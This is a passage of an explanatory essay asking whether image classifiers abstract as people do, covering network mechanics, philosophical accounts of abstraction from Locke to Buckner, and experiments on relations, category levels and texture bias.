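# Do image classifiers abstract as people do? The evidence on colour, shape and deformation

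## How image classifiers work, and the argument that they abstract

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, scores it for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "chair", "school bus" or "Samoyed", and returns the category with the highest score. Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on labelled pictures rather than from a programmer's rules.

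A good image classifier can label two photographs "chair" even when they differ in colour, lighting, angle and almost every pixel. Some philosophers and computer scientists, including the philosopher Cameron Buckner, regard this as abstraction. On their view, the network keeps what makes something a chair and drops the rest, roughly as a person with a general idea of a chair does. Sceptics reply that the networks may resemble people only in the answers they give. To judge between these views, we need to know how the networks work, and in particular what they keep and what they ignore.

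### Training on labelled pictures

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier is a function that turns that grid into a list of scores. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions. Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are useless.

To train the network, the program runs a batch of labelled images through it and compares the scores with the correct labels. It commonly does this by converting the scores into shares that add up to 1 and taking the negative logarithm of the correct category's share. The result, called the loss, is 1.61 for a share of 0.2 and only 0.11 for a share of 0.9. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch. When the loss stops falling, developers measure accuracy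 on images they had held back from training.

Nobody tells the network about ears, legs or outlines. It has to learn what is relevant from the labels, so their origin matters. The standard example is ImageNet, an image collection whose categories are nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. "Trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a smaller benchmark from 2012, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues described how they made it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The benchmark has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, each with one label. They searched the web for each category's synonyms in several languages, then paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture showed the named object. To get variety, they encouraged the workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter, the number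 of objects in view, or whether the object was partly hidden. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

The network that made the benchmark famous has 60 million weights, which is small by later standards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. It has five convolutional layers, some followed by max-pooling, then three layers in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. The last layer produces 1,000 scores. On the 2010 version of the benchmark, the network's top answer was wrong for 37.5% of images, considerably better than any earlier result.

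### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position.

A one-dimensional example shows what this does. A row of nine pixels, 0 0 4 4 4 0 0 0 0, contains a bright object three pixels wide. The filter (−1, +1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it gives a positive number wherever brightness rises from left to right, which here is at the object's left edge. The output is 0 4 0 0 −4 0 0 0. Most networks then replace negative numbers with zero. Next, max-pooling divides the eight numbers into two windows of four and keeps only the largest in each, which leaves 4 and 0.

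| Object | Pixels | Filter response, negatives set to zero | After max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 0 4 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 0 4 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 4, 0 |
| One place right | 0 0 0 4 4 4 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 4, 0 |
| Three places right | 0 0 0 0 0 4 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 0 | 0, 4 |
| Half a place right | 0 0 2 4 4 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 2, 0 |

When the object moves one place, the filter response moves with it, but the pooled output stays the same. When the object moves three places, the edge crosses into the other window and the pooled output changes. Pooling therefore tolerates only small shifts, and not reliably, because an edge near the border of a window can cross it in one step. Kainz calls this approximate invariance in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Imperial College London. He adds that networks that move their windows in wide steps sample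 the signal too coarsely to keep all its information.

The last row of the table shows a subtler failure. When the object moves by half a pixel, the pixels at its two ends each record half the brightness, so the filter response changes form instead of just moving. McGreivy and Hakim (2022) make this point in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, where they set out to correct what they call a common misconception. Even in a layer without pooling, sharing weights across positions only guarantees that the response follows the image when it shifts by a whole number of pixels.

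Real filters are two-dimensional, each layer has many of them, and training sets their weights. Each layer works on the output of the one before. Early filters typically respond to edges, later ones to arrangements of edges, and even later ones to things like parts of familiar objects. A pooled value deeper in the network depends on a larger area of the image, so tolerance to shifts grows from layer to layer.

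### Attention

Vision transformers don't use convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and treated the patches as a language model treats words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a learned vector, the position embedding, which marks the patch's place in the image. An extra vector, which doesn't correspond to any patch, collects the information used for the final classification.

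The layers that follow exchange information between patches through a mechanism called attention. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) explain the arithmetic in *Deep Learning for AI*. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each patch's vector. Multiplying one patch's query by another's key gives a number for how well the two match. The layer rescales these numbers to add up to 1, then uses them as weights to average the values. For example, if three patches have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 10, 0 and 5, the result is 7.5. A patch containing an ear can therefore draw on a patch containing a tail on the far side of the picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbours.

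That calculation does not depend on the order of the patches. Without position embeddings, a vision transformer would give a photograph the same scores if someone shuffled its patches. The embeddings prevent this, but at the start of training they contain no information about which patches are next to each other, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from its data.

That takes a lot of data. When trained only on ImageNet, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After preliminary training on about 300 million images, their largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network first trained on the same images. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", inductive bias being the assumptions a designer builds in before training. *An Image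 is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) treated every pixel as its own patch. The method needs too much computation to be practical, but the networks still performed very well, so a classifier does not strictly need even the built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

### Invariance, equivariance and selectivity

Suppose T is some change to an image, such as a shift of one pixel to the right, and f is the classifier or one of its layers. Then f is invariant to T if

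f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x.

*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) uses this definition, as do many other sources, and it is all that is meant by saying a classifier "ignores" something. A function is equivariant if its output changes in a matching and predictable way, so that f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is the corresponding change to the output. In the toy example, the filter response is equivariant to a shift of one place because it shifts too, while the pooled output for that object stays the same. Which property is useful depends on the task. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 16* (2025), on computer vision, gives the example of moving a cat across a photograph, which should not change the label "cat" but should change the answer of a program that locates the cat.

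Invariance alone does not make a classifier useful, since a function that outputs "chair" for every image is invariant to every change. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, use such constant functions to motivate a second requirement, selectivity. In their strict version, two images may receive the same output only if one is a transformed copy of the other. Classification needs a looser version, in which inputs get different outputs if they differ in what matters for the task. Pictures of two different Samoyeds should get the same label, although neither is a shifted or rotated copy of the other.

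An invariance can be useful to a classifier and still be too broad. In *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks*, Pal, Boddeti and Savvides (2017) give the example of a digit classifier, which should recognise a tilted 6. But a 6 turned through 180 degrees is a 9, so a classifier with full rotation invariance cannot tell the two apart. It should tolerate rotations of up to about 90 degrees either way and be sensitive to larger ones. They also let networks learn their own pooling weights, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet, and got results comparable to ordinary pooling. Many of the learned windows covered one continuous range of positions. Some came close to plain averaging although they had started from random weights, and a few let almost nothing through. This is modest evidence, from an exploratory study of shifts only, that networks learn tolerance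 over a limited range from the data.

Invariance is useful mostly because it lets a classifier learn from fewer examples. Anselmi and colleagues consider an object that fills a window of k by k pixels somewhere in an image of p by p pixels. If every object is already centred, a simple linear learner needs fewer examples by a factor of (p/k)². For a 50-pixel-wide object in a 200-pixel-wide image, it needs one-sixteenth as many.

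But the formula applies only when T is an operation on images. Turning a real chair around is not one, because the new photograph shows surfaces that the old one did not contain. For smooth bending and stretching, Anselmi and colleagues ask for stability, meaning that a small deformation should change the output only a little. They do not think exact invariance is desirable there.

An image classifier has to be insensitive to large differences in pose and background, but sensitive to the minute differences that separate a dog from a wolf. In 2015, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton called this problem the selectivity–invariance dilemma. Their example was the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Photographs of two Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ at nearly every pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position, against similar backgrounds, can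 be nearly identical. Any method that works more or less directly on raw pixels will therefore group the wrong pictures together. Their solution was to use many layers, each of which can make the classifier a little more sensitive to the differences that matter and a little less sensitive to the rest.

The history of the field fits this description. In *Rethink Deep Learning with Invariance in Data Representation*, Qi, Zeng and Wang (2024) recount that before deep learning, engineers designed features by hand to be invariant to shifts, rotations and changes of scale, but these features could not discriminate well enough for a task the size of ImageNet. The learned networks that replaced them discriminated very well and had almost no built-in symmetry, typically just equivariance to shifts.

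### Where the invariances come from

Some invariance comes from the architecture, the fixed layout of a network's layers. A Princeton University lecture text on convolutional networks contrasts them with a plain network that connects every pixel to every unit. The plain network needs vast amounts of data before it can treat a cat on the left and a cat on the right as the same thing. Convolution and pooling provide part of this invariance without training, but it is approximate and covers only position, not colour, lighting or the angle of view.

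Developers add more invariance by altering the training images. They crop, tilt, tint or blur a picture but keep its label, so training penalises the network if the alteration changes its answer. This invariance is learned in the weights, so it adds no computation when the classifier is in use. Some methods use altered copies without labels. In contrastive learning, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, training pushes the network to produce similar vectors for two distorted versions of one image and dissimilar vectors for different images. Without the second requirement, a network could satisfy the first perfectly by producing the same vector for every image. In both approaches, people choose the distortions, so the network is trained to ignore differences that they consider irrelevant.

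A classifier also learns from the labels which differences between images to ignore. Every Samoyed in ImageNet has the same label, whether it is asleep on a sofa or running through snow, so training pushes the classifier towards the same answer for both. No single list of irrelevant features holds for all classifiers, because the differences that matter depend on the labels. PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark, had a single category for dogs, so a classifier trained on it should ignore the difference between a Samoyed's coat and a husky's. The 2012 ImageNet benchmark has 120 dog breeds, many of which Russakovsky and colleagues included deliberately to test finer distinctions, and a classifier needs such differences to tell the breeds apart.

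A label also gives a classifier very little information. Picking one category out of 1,000 conveys at most log₂(1000), or about 10, bits, according to a formula given by Bengio and colleagues, and the label doesn't indicate which part of the picture it refers to. If most photographs of a breed happened to show grass, relying on the grass would lower the training loss too.

### The argument in four premises

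Many researchers think that this shedding of irrelevant detail is the reason deep networks work at all. Tomasini (2023) sets out the hypothesis: the networks succeed by building internal representations that are insensitive to whatever does not bear on the task, and this makes the learning problem much smaller than the raw number of pixels suggests. From there it is a short way to the claim about abstraction. Spelled out, the argument runs:

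1. People abstract by ignoring features that are irrelevant to a category.
2. Classifiers learn to ignore irrelevant variation.
3. What classifiers keep is what people keep.
4. Classifiers' invariances hold on new kinds of image, as people's do.

Therefore classifiers abstract as people do. Someone who accepts only the first two premises can still hold that classifiers abstract in some sense, perhaps one very different from ours. Premise 3 is needed to show that their abstractions have the same content as ours, and premise 4 to show that they cover the same range of cases.

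Premise 1 is true only if human abstraction consists of leaving out irrelevant features, or if leaving them out is at least enough to produce it. If people also need to grasp how parts relate, or what a chair is for, then a system could ignore every irrelevant feature and still not abstract as people do. The premise also needs a standard of relevance that does not depend on what people happen to ignore, or it becomes empty. One possible standard counts a feature as irrelevant if changing it never changes whether the thing belongs to the category. By that standard, rotation is irrelevant to "chair" but relevant to "6", which becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

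Premise 2 is nearly trivial if it concerns only a classifier's output. Any accurate classifier gives most Samoyeds the same label, so its output is invariant across them, and even an enormous table of memorised pictures could achieve that for the pictures it contains. The premise is more interesting if it concerns the network's internal representations of pictures it has never processed. The representations of two Samoyeds should then be closer to each other than to that of the wolf. High accuracy does not establish this. A better test changes one nuisance while holding everything else fixed, and measures how much the output or an inner layer changes. The argument also risks equivocating on "irrelevant". In premise 2 the word means irrelevant to the label list, so the argument works only if that list divides the world roughly as people do.

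Premise 3 is true only if people and classifiers agree even on images where features that normally occur together have been separated. In ordinary photographs, they nearly always occur together. A Samoyed has white fur, pointed ears, a curled tail and a characteristic outline, so one observer could rely on the fur and another on the outline, and they would never disagree. The classifier must also give the same output for images that look the same to people, and different outputs for images that look different in kind. Deep learning's strong results in object and speech recognition do not settle whether classifiers meet these conditions, and the field's founders have not treated the question as settled. Bengio and colleagues attribute adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to fool a network, to a large difference between the information that people use and the information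 that networks use.

The problem with premise 4 is that the definition requires invariance "for every image", while training can enforce it only on the training images and their altered copies. Whether the invariance extends to sketches, paintings or photographs from an unfamiliar sort of camera has to be tested. Machine-learning theory has mostly assumed that test images come from the same source as the training images, which Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic. In 2021 they judged the systems of the day less robust than people when that source changes. Since people misread strange pictures too, the premise requires only that a classifier's performance on new kinds of image falls by about as much as a person's, and on the same pictures.

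## What abstraction is, and whether ignoring features is enough for it

Premise 1 was that people abstract by ignoring features that are irrelevant to a category. Philosophers have argued about this since the seventeenth century, usually with the example of a triangle. Anyone who has learned geometry can think about triangles in general, yet every triangle they have seen had particular side lengths and angles. Philosophers disagree about how people get from those particular triangles to the general idea.

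### Three accounts of the general triangle

John Locke's view, in 1690, was roughly that we form a general idea, such as that of a triangle, by comparing examples, keeping what they share and dropping the rest. Premise 1 is a version of this view. Locke wrote that the resulting idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene nor of any other sort, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley thought this absurd, since nobody can picture a triangle whose sides are both equal and unequal. In 1710 he questioned whether two children must really have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies" before they can chat about their sugar-plums.

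Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, retells this dispute and hopes that Locke did not mean a mental picture. Leaving things out has another difficulty, because to drop everything except three-sidedness, a person must already be able to pick out three-sidedness in figures that look quite different. A definition doesn't help much, because "side" and "angle" are themselves abstractions for a system that starts from light on a retina or from pixel values.

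Berkeley and David Hume tried to do without general ideas. On their account, we think of one particular triangle and let it stand for all the others, taking care to use only the features it shares with them. Someone who draws a right-angled triangle might notice that the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest, and wrongly conclude that this is true of triangles without a right angle. To avoid the mistake, the person has to know which features of the drawing the reasoning relied on and think of other triangles that would expose the error. Hume attributed our ability to think of suitable examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", and admitted that he could not explain it.

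A third account, from mathematics, defines an abstract property as one that stays the same under some set of transformations. This works very well for triangles. An affine map is any combination of shifts, rotations, reflections, stretches and shears of a flat surface. Each map has six adjustable numbers, and choosing where a triangle's three corners go fixes all six. So for any two triangles, some affine map turns one into the other, but no affine map turns a triangle into a square.

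The same maps fail for four-sided figures, though, because they keep parallel lines parallel. They can turn a square into any parallelogram but never into a figure with no parallel sides. Each category needs its own set of transformations, and nobody has found a set for "chair". Buckner agrees with Ludwig Wittgenstein and psychologists such as Eleanor Rosch that everyday categories like this have no perfectly invariant core.

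### Buckner's transformational abstraction

Buckner proposes relaxing the mathematical account and using it to repair the other two. He asks for tolerance, which comes in degrees, instead of perfect invariance. He calls the process transformational abstraction and argues that convolutional networks carry it out.

Nuisance variation means differences such as size, position and rotation that change how a thing looks without changing what it is. The same few nuisances affect nearly every category, so a system that has learned to cope with them for chairs has already learned much of what it needs for tables.

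Each view of an object can be treated as a point in a space, where the distance between two points measures how different the views look. Each category occupies a region of this space. At first, nuisance variation leaves the points poorly arranged for telling categories apart, as with the Samoyeds and the white wolf. Borrowing from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues, Buckner compares the regions for different categories to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Successive layers of the network, or of the brain's visual system, unfold the sheets until a flat boundary can separate them.

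The smallest example of such a tangle has two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1). A patch is an edge if its pixels differ and plain if they match. The direction of the edge is the nuisance. In raw pixel values, the two edges are 1.41 apart, while each is only 1 away from either plain patch. No straight line can separate edges from plain patches either, because the midpoint between the two edges is also the midpoint between the two plain patches. The table shows what happens when a layer applies two filters, replaces negative results with zero and keeps the larger result.

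| Patch | Pixels | Filter (−1, +1) | Filter (+1, −1) | After max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, dark to bright | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge, bright to dark | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain, dark | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edges now give 1 and both plain patches give 0, so any threshold in between separates edges from plain patches. Buckner thinks this is the mechanism that Locke lacked. The filters detect a feature in each of its forms, and pooling keeps the information that one of those forms occurred but discards which one. Repeated over many layers, this brings triangles together too. For Buckner, they only have to end up closer to each other than to squares, not all at the same point. This also makes sense of Locke's odd phrase, since a region of the space can contain equilateral and scalene triangles without being either.

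Hume's problem is how to go the other way, from the category to an example. Buckner suggests that a system that can unfold the sheets might also fold them up again. It would take a point in the chair region, run the transformations backwards and arrive at a particular chair in a particular pose. Pooling seems to rule this out, because we cannot tell from an output of 1 in the table which way the edge ran.

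Buckner has two answers. The first is that generative networks can fill in lost detail with whatever is most probable. By 2015, one could produce pictures of new chairs from many angles. The second is a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that details such as position and size were easiest to recover from a network's deepest layers. This finding also matters for premise 1, because a network can ignore size in the labels it gives, calling a large and a small chair both "chair", while still recording their sizes internally.

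Buckner counts one way of representing images as more abstract than another, relative to a set of tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome. Tolerance therefore counts as abstraction by definition, and a sceptic may reject the definition. Buckner does not claim to explain concepts in Gottlob Frege's sense, which different people can share and which have objective standards of correct use. He allows that networks may need extra components to discover mathematical properties, and he doesn't think his theory has to explain their errors on deliberately altered images.

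The networks of 2018 also made many mistakes at his favourite task, labelling chairs. Their accuracy at it on the PASCAL VOC benchmark was 50 to 70%, and chairs were the hardest of the benchmark's 20 categories. Vision transformers have since matched convolutional networks without using convolution and pooling in this way, so his account of the mechanism cannot be complete. The picture of tangled regions could still apply to them.

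His later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, puts the theory in a wider setting. Its first chapter, *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (Buckner, 2023), defends the view that minds can acquire abstract knowledge from experience without innate theories or concepts. Buckner accepts that minds need some structure to start with, since a mind with none would learn no more from experience than a slab of rock does. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus describe empiricism as the view that there is no innate knowledge, no innate format for representing things and hardly any built-in procedure for learning. Buckner replies that nearly every influential empiricist has assumed much more built-in structure than that. He proposes to settle the dispute by building some systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities to learn, and comparing how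 they perform.

The book also supplements perception with components modelled on memory, imagination, attention and social understanding. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a 2025 commentary on the website wordsandobjects.net, disputes the part about imagination. Buckner relies there on generative adversarial networks, which turn points in an abstract space into new pictures. He hopes they can answer a challenge that the philosopher Jerry Fodor put to Hume.

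Someone who has often heard a bell before dinner will think of food when they hear one. Fodor wanted to know how this happens, given that the present thought of a bell contains no record of those dinners. According to the commentary, a network's ability to produce a picture of a bell doesn't explain why the bell leads to food. This objection seems right, but it counts against Buckner's theory of association, not against his earlier and more modest claim that a network can get from a category to an example.

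### Whether similarity presupposes what it should explain

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, makes a more basic objection. He accepts Buckner's description of convolutional networks and concludes that they inherit a flaw that Edmund Husserl found in the empiricist theory of abstraction more than a century ago.

A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. An empiricist can't distinguish these respects by calling one redness and the other triangularity, because those are the ideas the empiricist's theory is supposed to explain. The empiricist has to say instead that the first resemblance is like certain resemblances met before, and the second is like certain others. But those earlier resemblances also need to be sorted by respect, and so on without end.

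Lopes also puts the point as an argument from circularity:

1. Every concept has a content that stays identical from one use to the next.
2. Empiricists, and convolutional networks, build the content of concepts out of similarities.
3. Similarity presupposes identity, because two things can be alike only in some one respect.
4. So any explanation of content by similarity is circular.

His main reason for insisting on identity is that logical inference depends on it. From "all triangles have three sides" and "this is a triangle" it follows that this has three sides, but only if "triangle" means exactly the same thing both times, not just something similar.

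One reply is that a mechanism can group things that are alike in some respect without first having an idea of that respect. Nothing in the two-pixel example compares one resemblance with another. The filter weights determine which respect counts, and both edges produce exactly the same output. In an ordinary classifier, the labels determine the weights, which stops the regress. But people chose the labels, so the unity of the category came from them, and the network did not find it unaided. The same is true of contrastive learning, where people choose the distortions.

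Buckner can also reply that he never claimed to account for concepts of this sort. Lopes concedes that his argument works only if networks are supposed to explain concepts and the identity of objects, and he thinks they may well explain judgements of similarity. He proposes a hybrid in which a symbolic system handles identity, negation and words like "all" and "some", while statistical learning does the rest. He and Buckner agree more about what convolutional networks can do by themselves than his phrase "refuted theory" suggests.

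### Relations between parts

Premise 1 would also be inadequate if abstraction includes grasping how parts relate. Even a triangle requires its three lines to meet at their ends.

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) call a relation abstract if an observer can detect it regardless of what the related things are. For example, black pixels between two groups of white pixels form a concrete relation, while the pattern ABA, where A and B can be anything, is abstract.

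In their hardest test, each image showed two white polygons on a black background, one with a red dot at its centre. The correct answer was "more" if the polygon with the dot had more sides than the other, and "fewer" if it had fewer. They used two convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, AlexNet (the 2012 network described earlier) and the much deeper ResNet-50. They made 20,000 images of triangles, squares and pentagons in varying sizes and orientations, and trained the networks on 80% of them. On the rest, AlexNet scored 99.7% and ResNet-50 scored 100%.

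Then they doubled the number of sides on the polygons to six, eight or ten. Both networks scored 50%, which is chance. A version of AlexNet with only its last layer retrained scored 51%.

Twelve people did the same task without being told the rule. They had only 150 practice images, with feedback after each answer. On the new polygons, without feedback, they did about as well as at the end of practice. Not all of them found the rule. One did well in practice but badly afterwards, as Baker and colleagues would expect of someone who had memorised combinations of shapes.

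Baker and colleagues speculate that the networks relied on corner angles, which measure 60 degrees in a regular triangle, 90 in a square and 108 in a regular pentagon. In the training images, a dot near a 108-degree corner always meant "more" and a dot near a 60-degree corner always meant "fewer". The other polygon mattered only when the dot was in a square. The corners of the new polygons measure 120, 135 and 144 degrees, all wider than a pentagon's, so a network that treated wide corners as a sign of "more" would answer "more" every time. This matches the results after full retraining, when every "more" image came out right and every "fewer" image came out wrong.

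This is a very direct test of premise 1. On the training shapes, the networks handled changes of size, position and orientation almost perfectly, so they ignored the features they should have ignored, but they still had not learned the rule. Ignoring irrelevant features is therefore not enough for abstraction, at least if abstraction includes relations such as "has more sides than". The results for the study's other relations support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Accuracy at judging whether two outlines had the same shape was close to chance on new shapes. Accuracy at judging whether a dot lay inside a closed outline was about 66% on new kinds of shape, compared with 74% in training.

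*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* describes similar failures in models that link images with text. "Cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" mention the same objects, so a system that represents the objects but not their arrangement cannot tell them apart. The commentary reports tests by Lewis and colleagues on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP scored above 92% on single descriptions such as "red cube", but on captions in which the order of the objects mattered, it scored 26.8% on the training examples and 0% on new combinations. Conwell and Ullman had the image generator DALL-E 2 draw scenes with specified relations between objects, such as one hanging over another, and people judged that only 22.2% of 1,350 pictures matched their descriptions.

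Those systems date from 2021 and 2022, and ResNet-50 is older, so the results do not set a limit on what networks can do. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, compared many newer networks with people. Their first test used eleven four-sided figures, from the square to the completely irregular. They measured how different two figures look to people by how quickly and accurately people could spot one among copies of the other. Then they measured how far apart the two figures were in each network's internal representation.

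For the best networks, the correlation with people was close to 0.9. A symbolic model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides reached only 0.68, and adding it to one of the best networks did not improve the prediction. The networks differed mostly because of how much data they were trained on. Those trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images all did worse than the symbolic model, while those trained on about two billion images did much better.

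The newer networks did less well on the other tests. Using a more varied set of 68 shapes, Pajot and colleagues tried to predict from the networks how long people needed to find a shape they had just seen among similar ones. The best network's correlation with people was 0.54, which rose to 0.71 when they added a symbolic measure, the length of the shortest program that could draw the shape. This suggests that people use some structure the network lacks. In the last test, each network had to match photographs of 24 things, such as a giraffe or a key, with drawings made of a few lines, triangles, squares and ellipses. The best network ranked the correct drawing 2.2 on average, where 1 is perfect. Pajot and colleagues assumed that people would score perfectly, since anyone can recognise the drawings at once.

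These results overturn the older view that networks are insensitive to geometric regularity, but not the polygon result, because Pajot and colleagues measured how similar shapes are to one another and didn't test whether a network could learn a rule on some shapes and apply it to others. They also used the layer of each network that agreed best with people, which somewhat overstates how closely the networks match people.

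### From "poodle" to "animal"

People abstract at several levels. A poodle is also a dog, an animal and a living thing, and each step up requires ignoring more features. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a classifier to take those steps, because the loss described earlier is the same whether it mistakes a lizard for a cabbage or for another kind of lizard.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether networks organise categories as people do. They showed people three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. For a network, the odd one out was the picture left over when the two with the most similar vectors were paired. In one example from Lampinen and Greff's *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), people and networks both pick the birthday cake over a tapir and a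 sheep. In another, given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the networks pick the cat because they rely on features such as background colour and texture.

The study had 473 participants after exclusions, according to its preprint (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). Each participant judged 330 sets of three pictures, and five people saw each set. The pictures came from ImageNet, where dogs and birds are heavily over-represented, so the researchers merged its classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those. Some sets contained three things from different categories, some three from the same category, and some two from one category and one from another.

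The table gives the share of sets on which a network's choice matched the majority of people. Guessing would score 33.3%. The figures for people show how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

| Pictures in the set | People | Networks before extra training | Networks after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| All from one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
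| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4% to about 93% | up to 93.2% |

The best scores before the extra training are in the bottom row, which shows the task closest to what classifiers are trained to do. With three different categories, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 36.1%, hardly better than guessing. That network represented pictures of lizards similarly to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Two general-purpose models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did as well as the better networks in the "before" column, or slightly better.

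For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues started from an existing collection of human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects. Retraining a large network on so few pictures would damage what it already does well, so they froze a strong network and trained only a small added layer on the human choices. This raised the network's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then used it to generate millions of odd-one-out choices about ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks to reproduce those choices.

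Afterwards the lizards were close to other animals. The networks scored above the figure for people when all three categories differed, but this does not make them better than people at the task, because the comparison is with a majority, which evens out the quirks any one person has. The networks' uncertainty also matched how long people took to decide more closely than before. For sets of three different categories, the correlation rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5.

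About half of the improvement came from imitating a stronger network rather than from human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with a control teacher that had never learned from people. On the original collection of human choices, copying this teacher raised the ImageNet-trained transformer's score from 34.9% to 47.5%, while copying the human-trained teacher raised it to 60.5%.

The new organisation also helped with ordinary classification. When the networks learned each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

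Networks can therefore represent broad categories much as people do, but they do not learn to do so by sorting pictures into a thousand separate classes. They need other information about which differences to ignore at each level, and here people supplied a good part of it. This suggests that premise 1 leaves out the step of working out what is relevant, which people must do before they can ignore the rest. What is relevant changes with the question, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not account for context. If asked which of the fox, the starfish and the cat is the odd one out as a household pet, most people will switch from the starfish to the cat, but a network with one fixed set of distances between pictures will give the same answer as before.

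## Shape against texture: which one classifiers go by

Testing premise 3, that classifiers keep what people keep, requires separating features that normally occur together, such as an elephant's shape and its texture. Shape here means an object's contours, including the edges inside its outline. Texture means a fine, repeating surface pattern, such as fur or brick.

In 1988, long before anyone tried this on classifiers, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed people an unfamiliar wooden object and called it a "dax". According to Scientific American, they then brought out seven more objects and asked whether each was a dax. Some had the dax's shape but were larger or smaller, some had its size but were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched it in size and texture but not in shape. The participants were two- and three-year-olds and adults, according to a grant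 summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. They mostly extended the word to objects of the same shape, a habit psychologists call the shape bias. It suits everyday nouns, since china, steel and paper cups have different surfaces but roughly the same shape.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on a similar question. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur, while a bottle texture was a picture full of bottles standing side by side. They used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that later errors would not come from original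 pictures the networks could not recognise.

They then merged pairs of pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step until a trained network's responses to it meet two conditions. The responses at each position should resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the layout of contours. The pattern of which filters respond together, averaged over the whole image, should resemble that for the texture picture. Averaging discards position, so this second condition carries over the surface pattern but not the layout. The result was 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with elephant skin.

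People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. In total, 97 observers completed 48,560 trials across nine experiments, some of which used ordinary photographs, silhouettes or line drawings.

The score for an observer, human or network, is

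shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the image's shape and N_texture the number that match its texture. In 80 of the images both come from the same category, so 1,200 count. Suppose a network's answer matches the shape on 180 of these, the texture on 620 and neither on 400. Its shape bias is 180/800, or 22.5%. The 400 other answers drop out.

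People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", followed by "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but those look so unlike photographs that unfamiliarity might have explained the failures. Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict images to avoid that problem.

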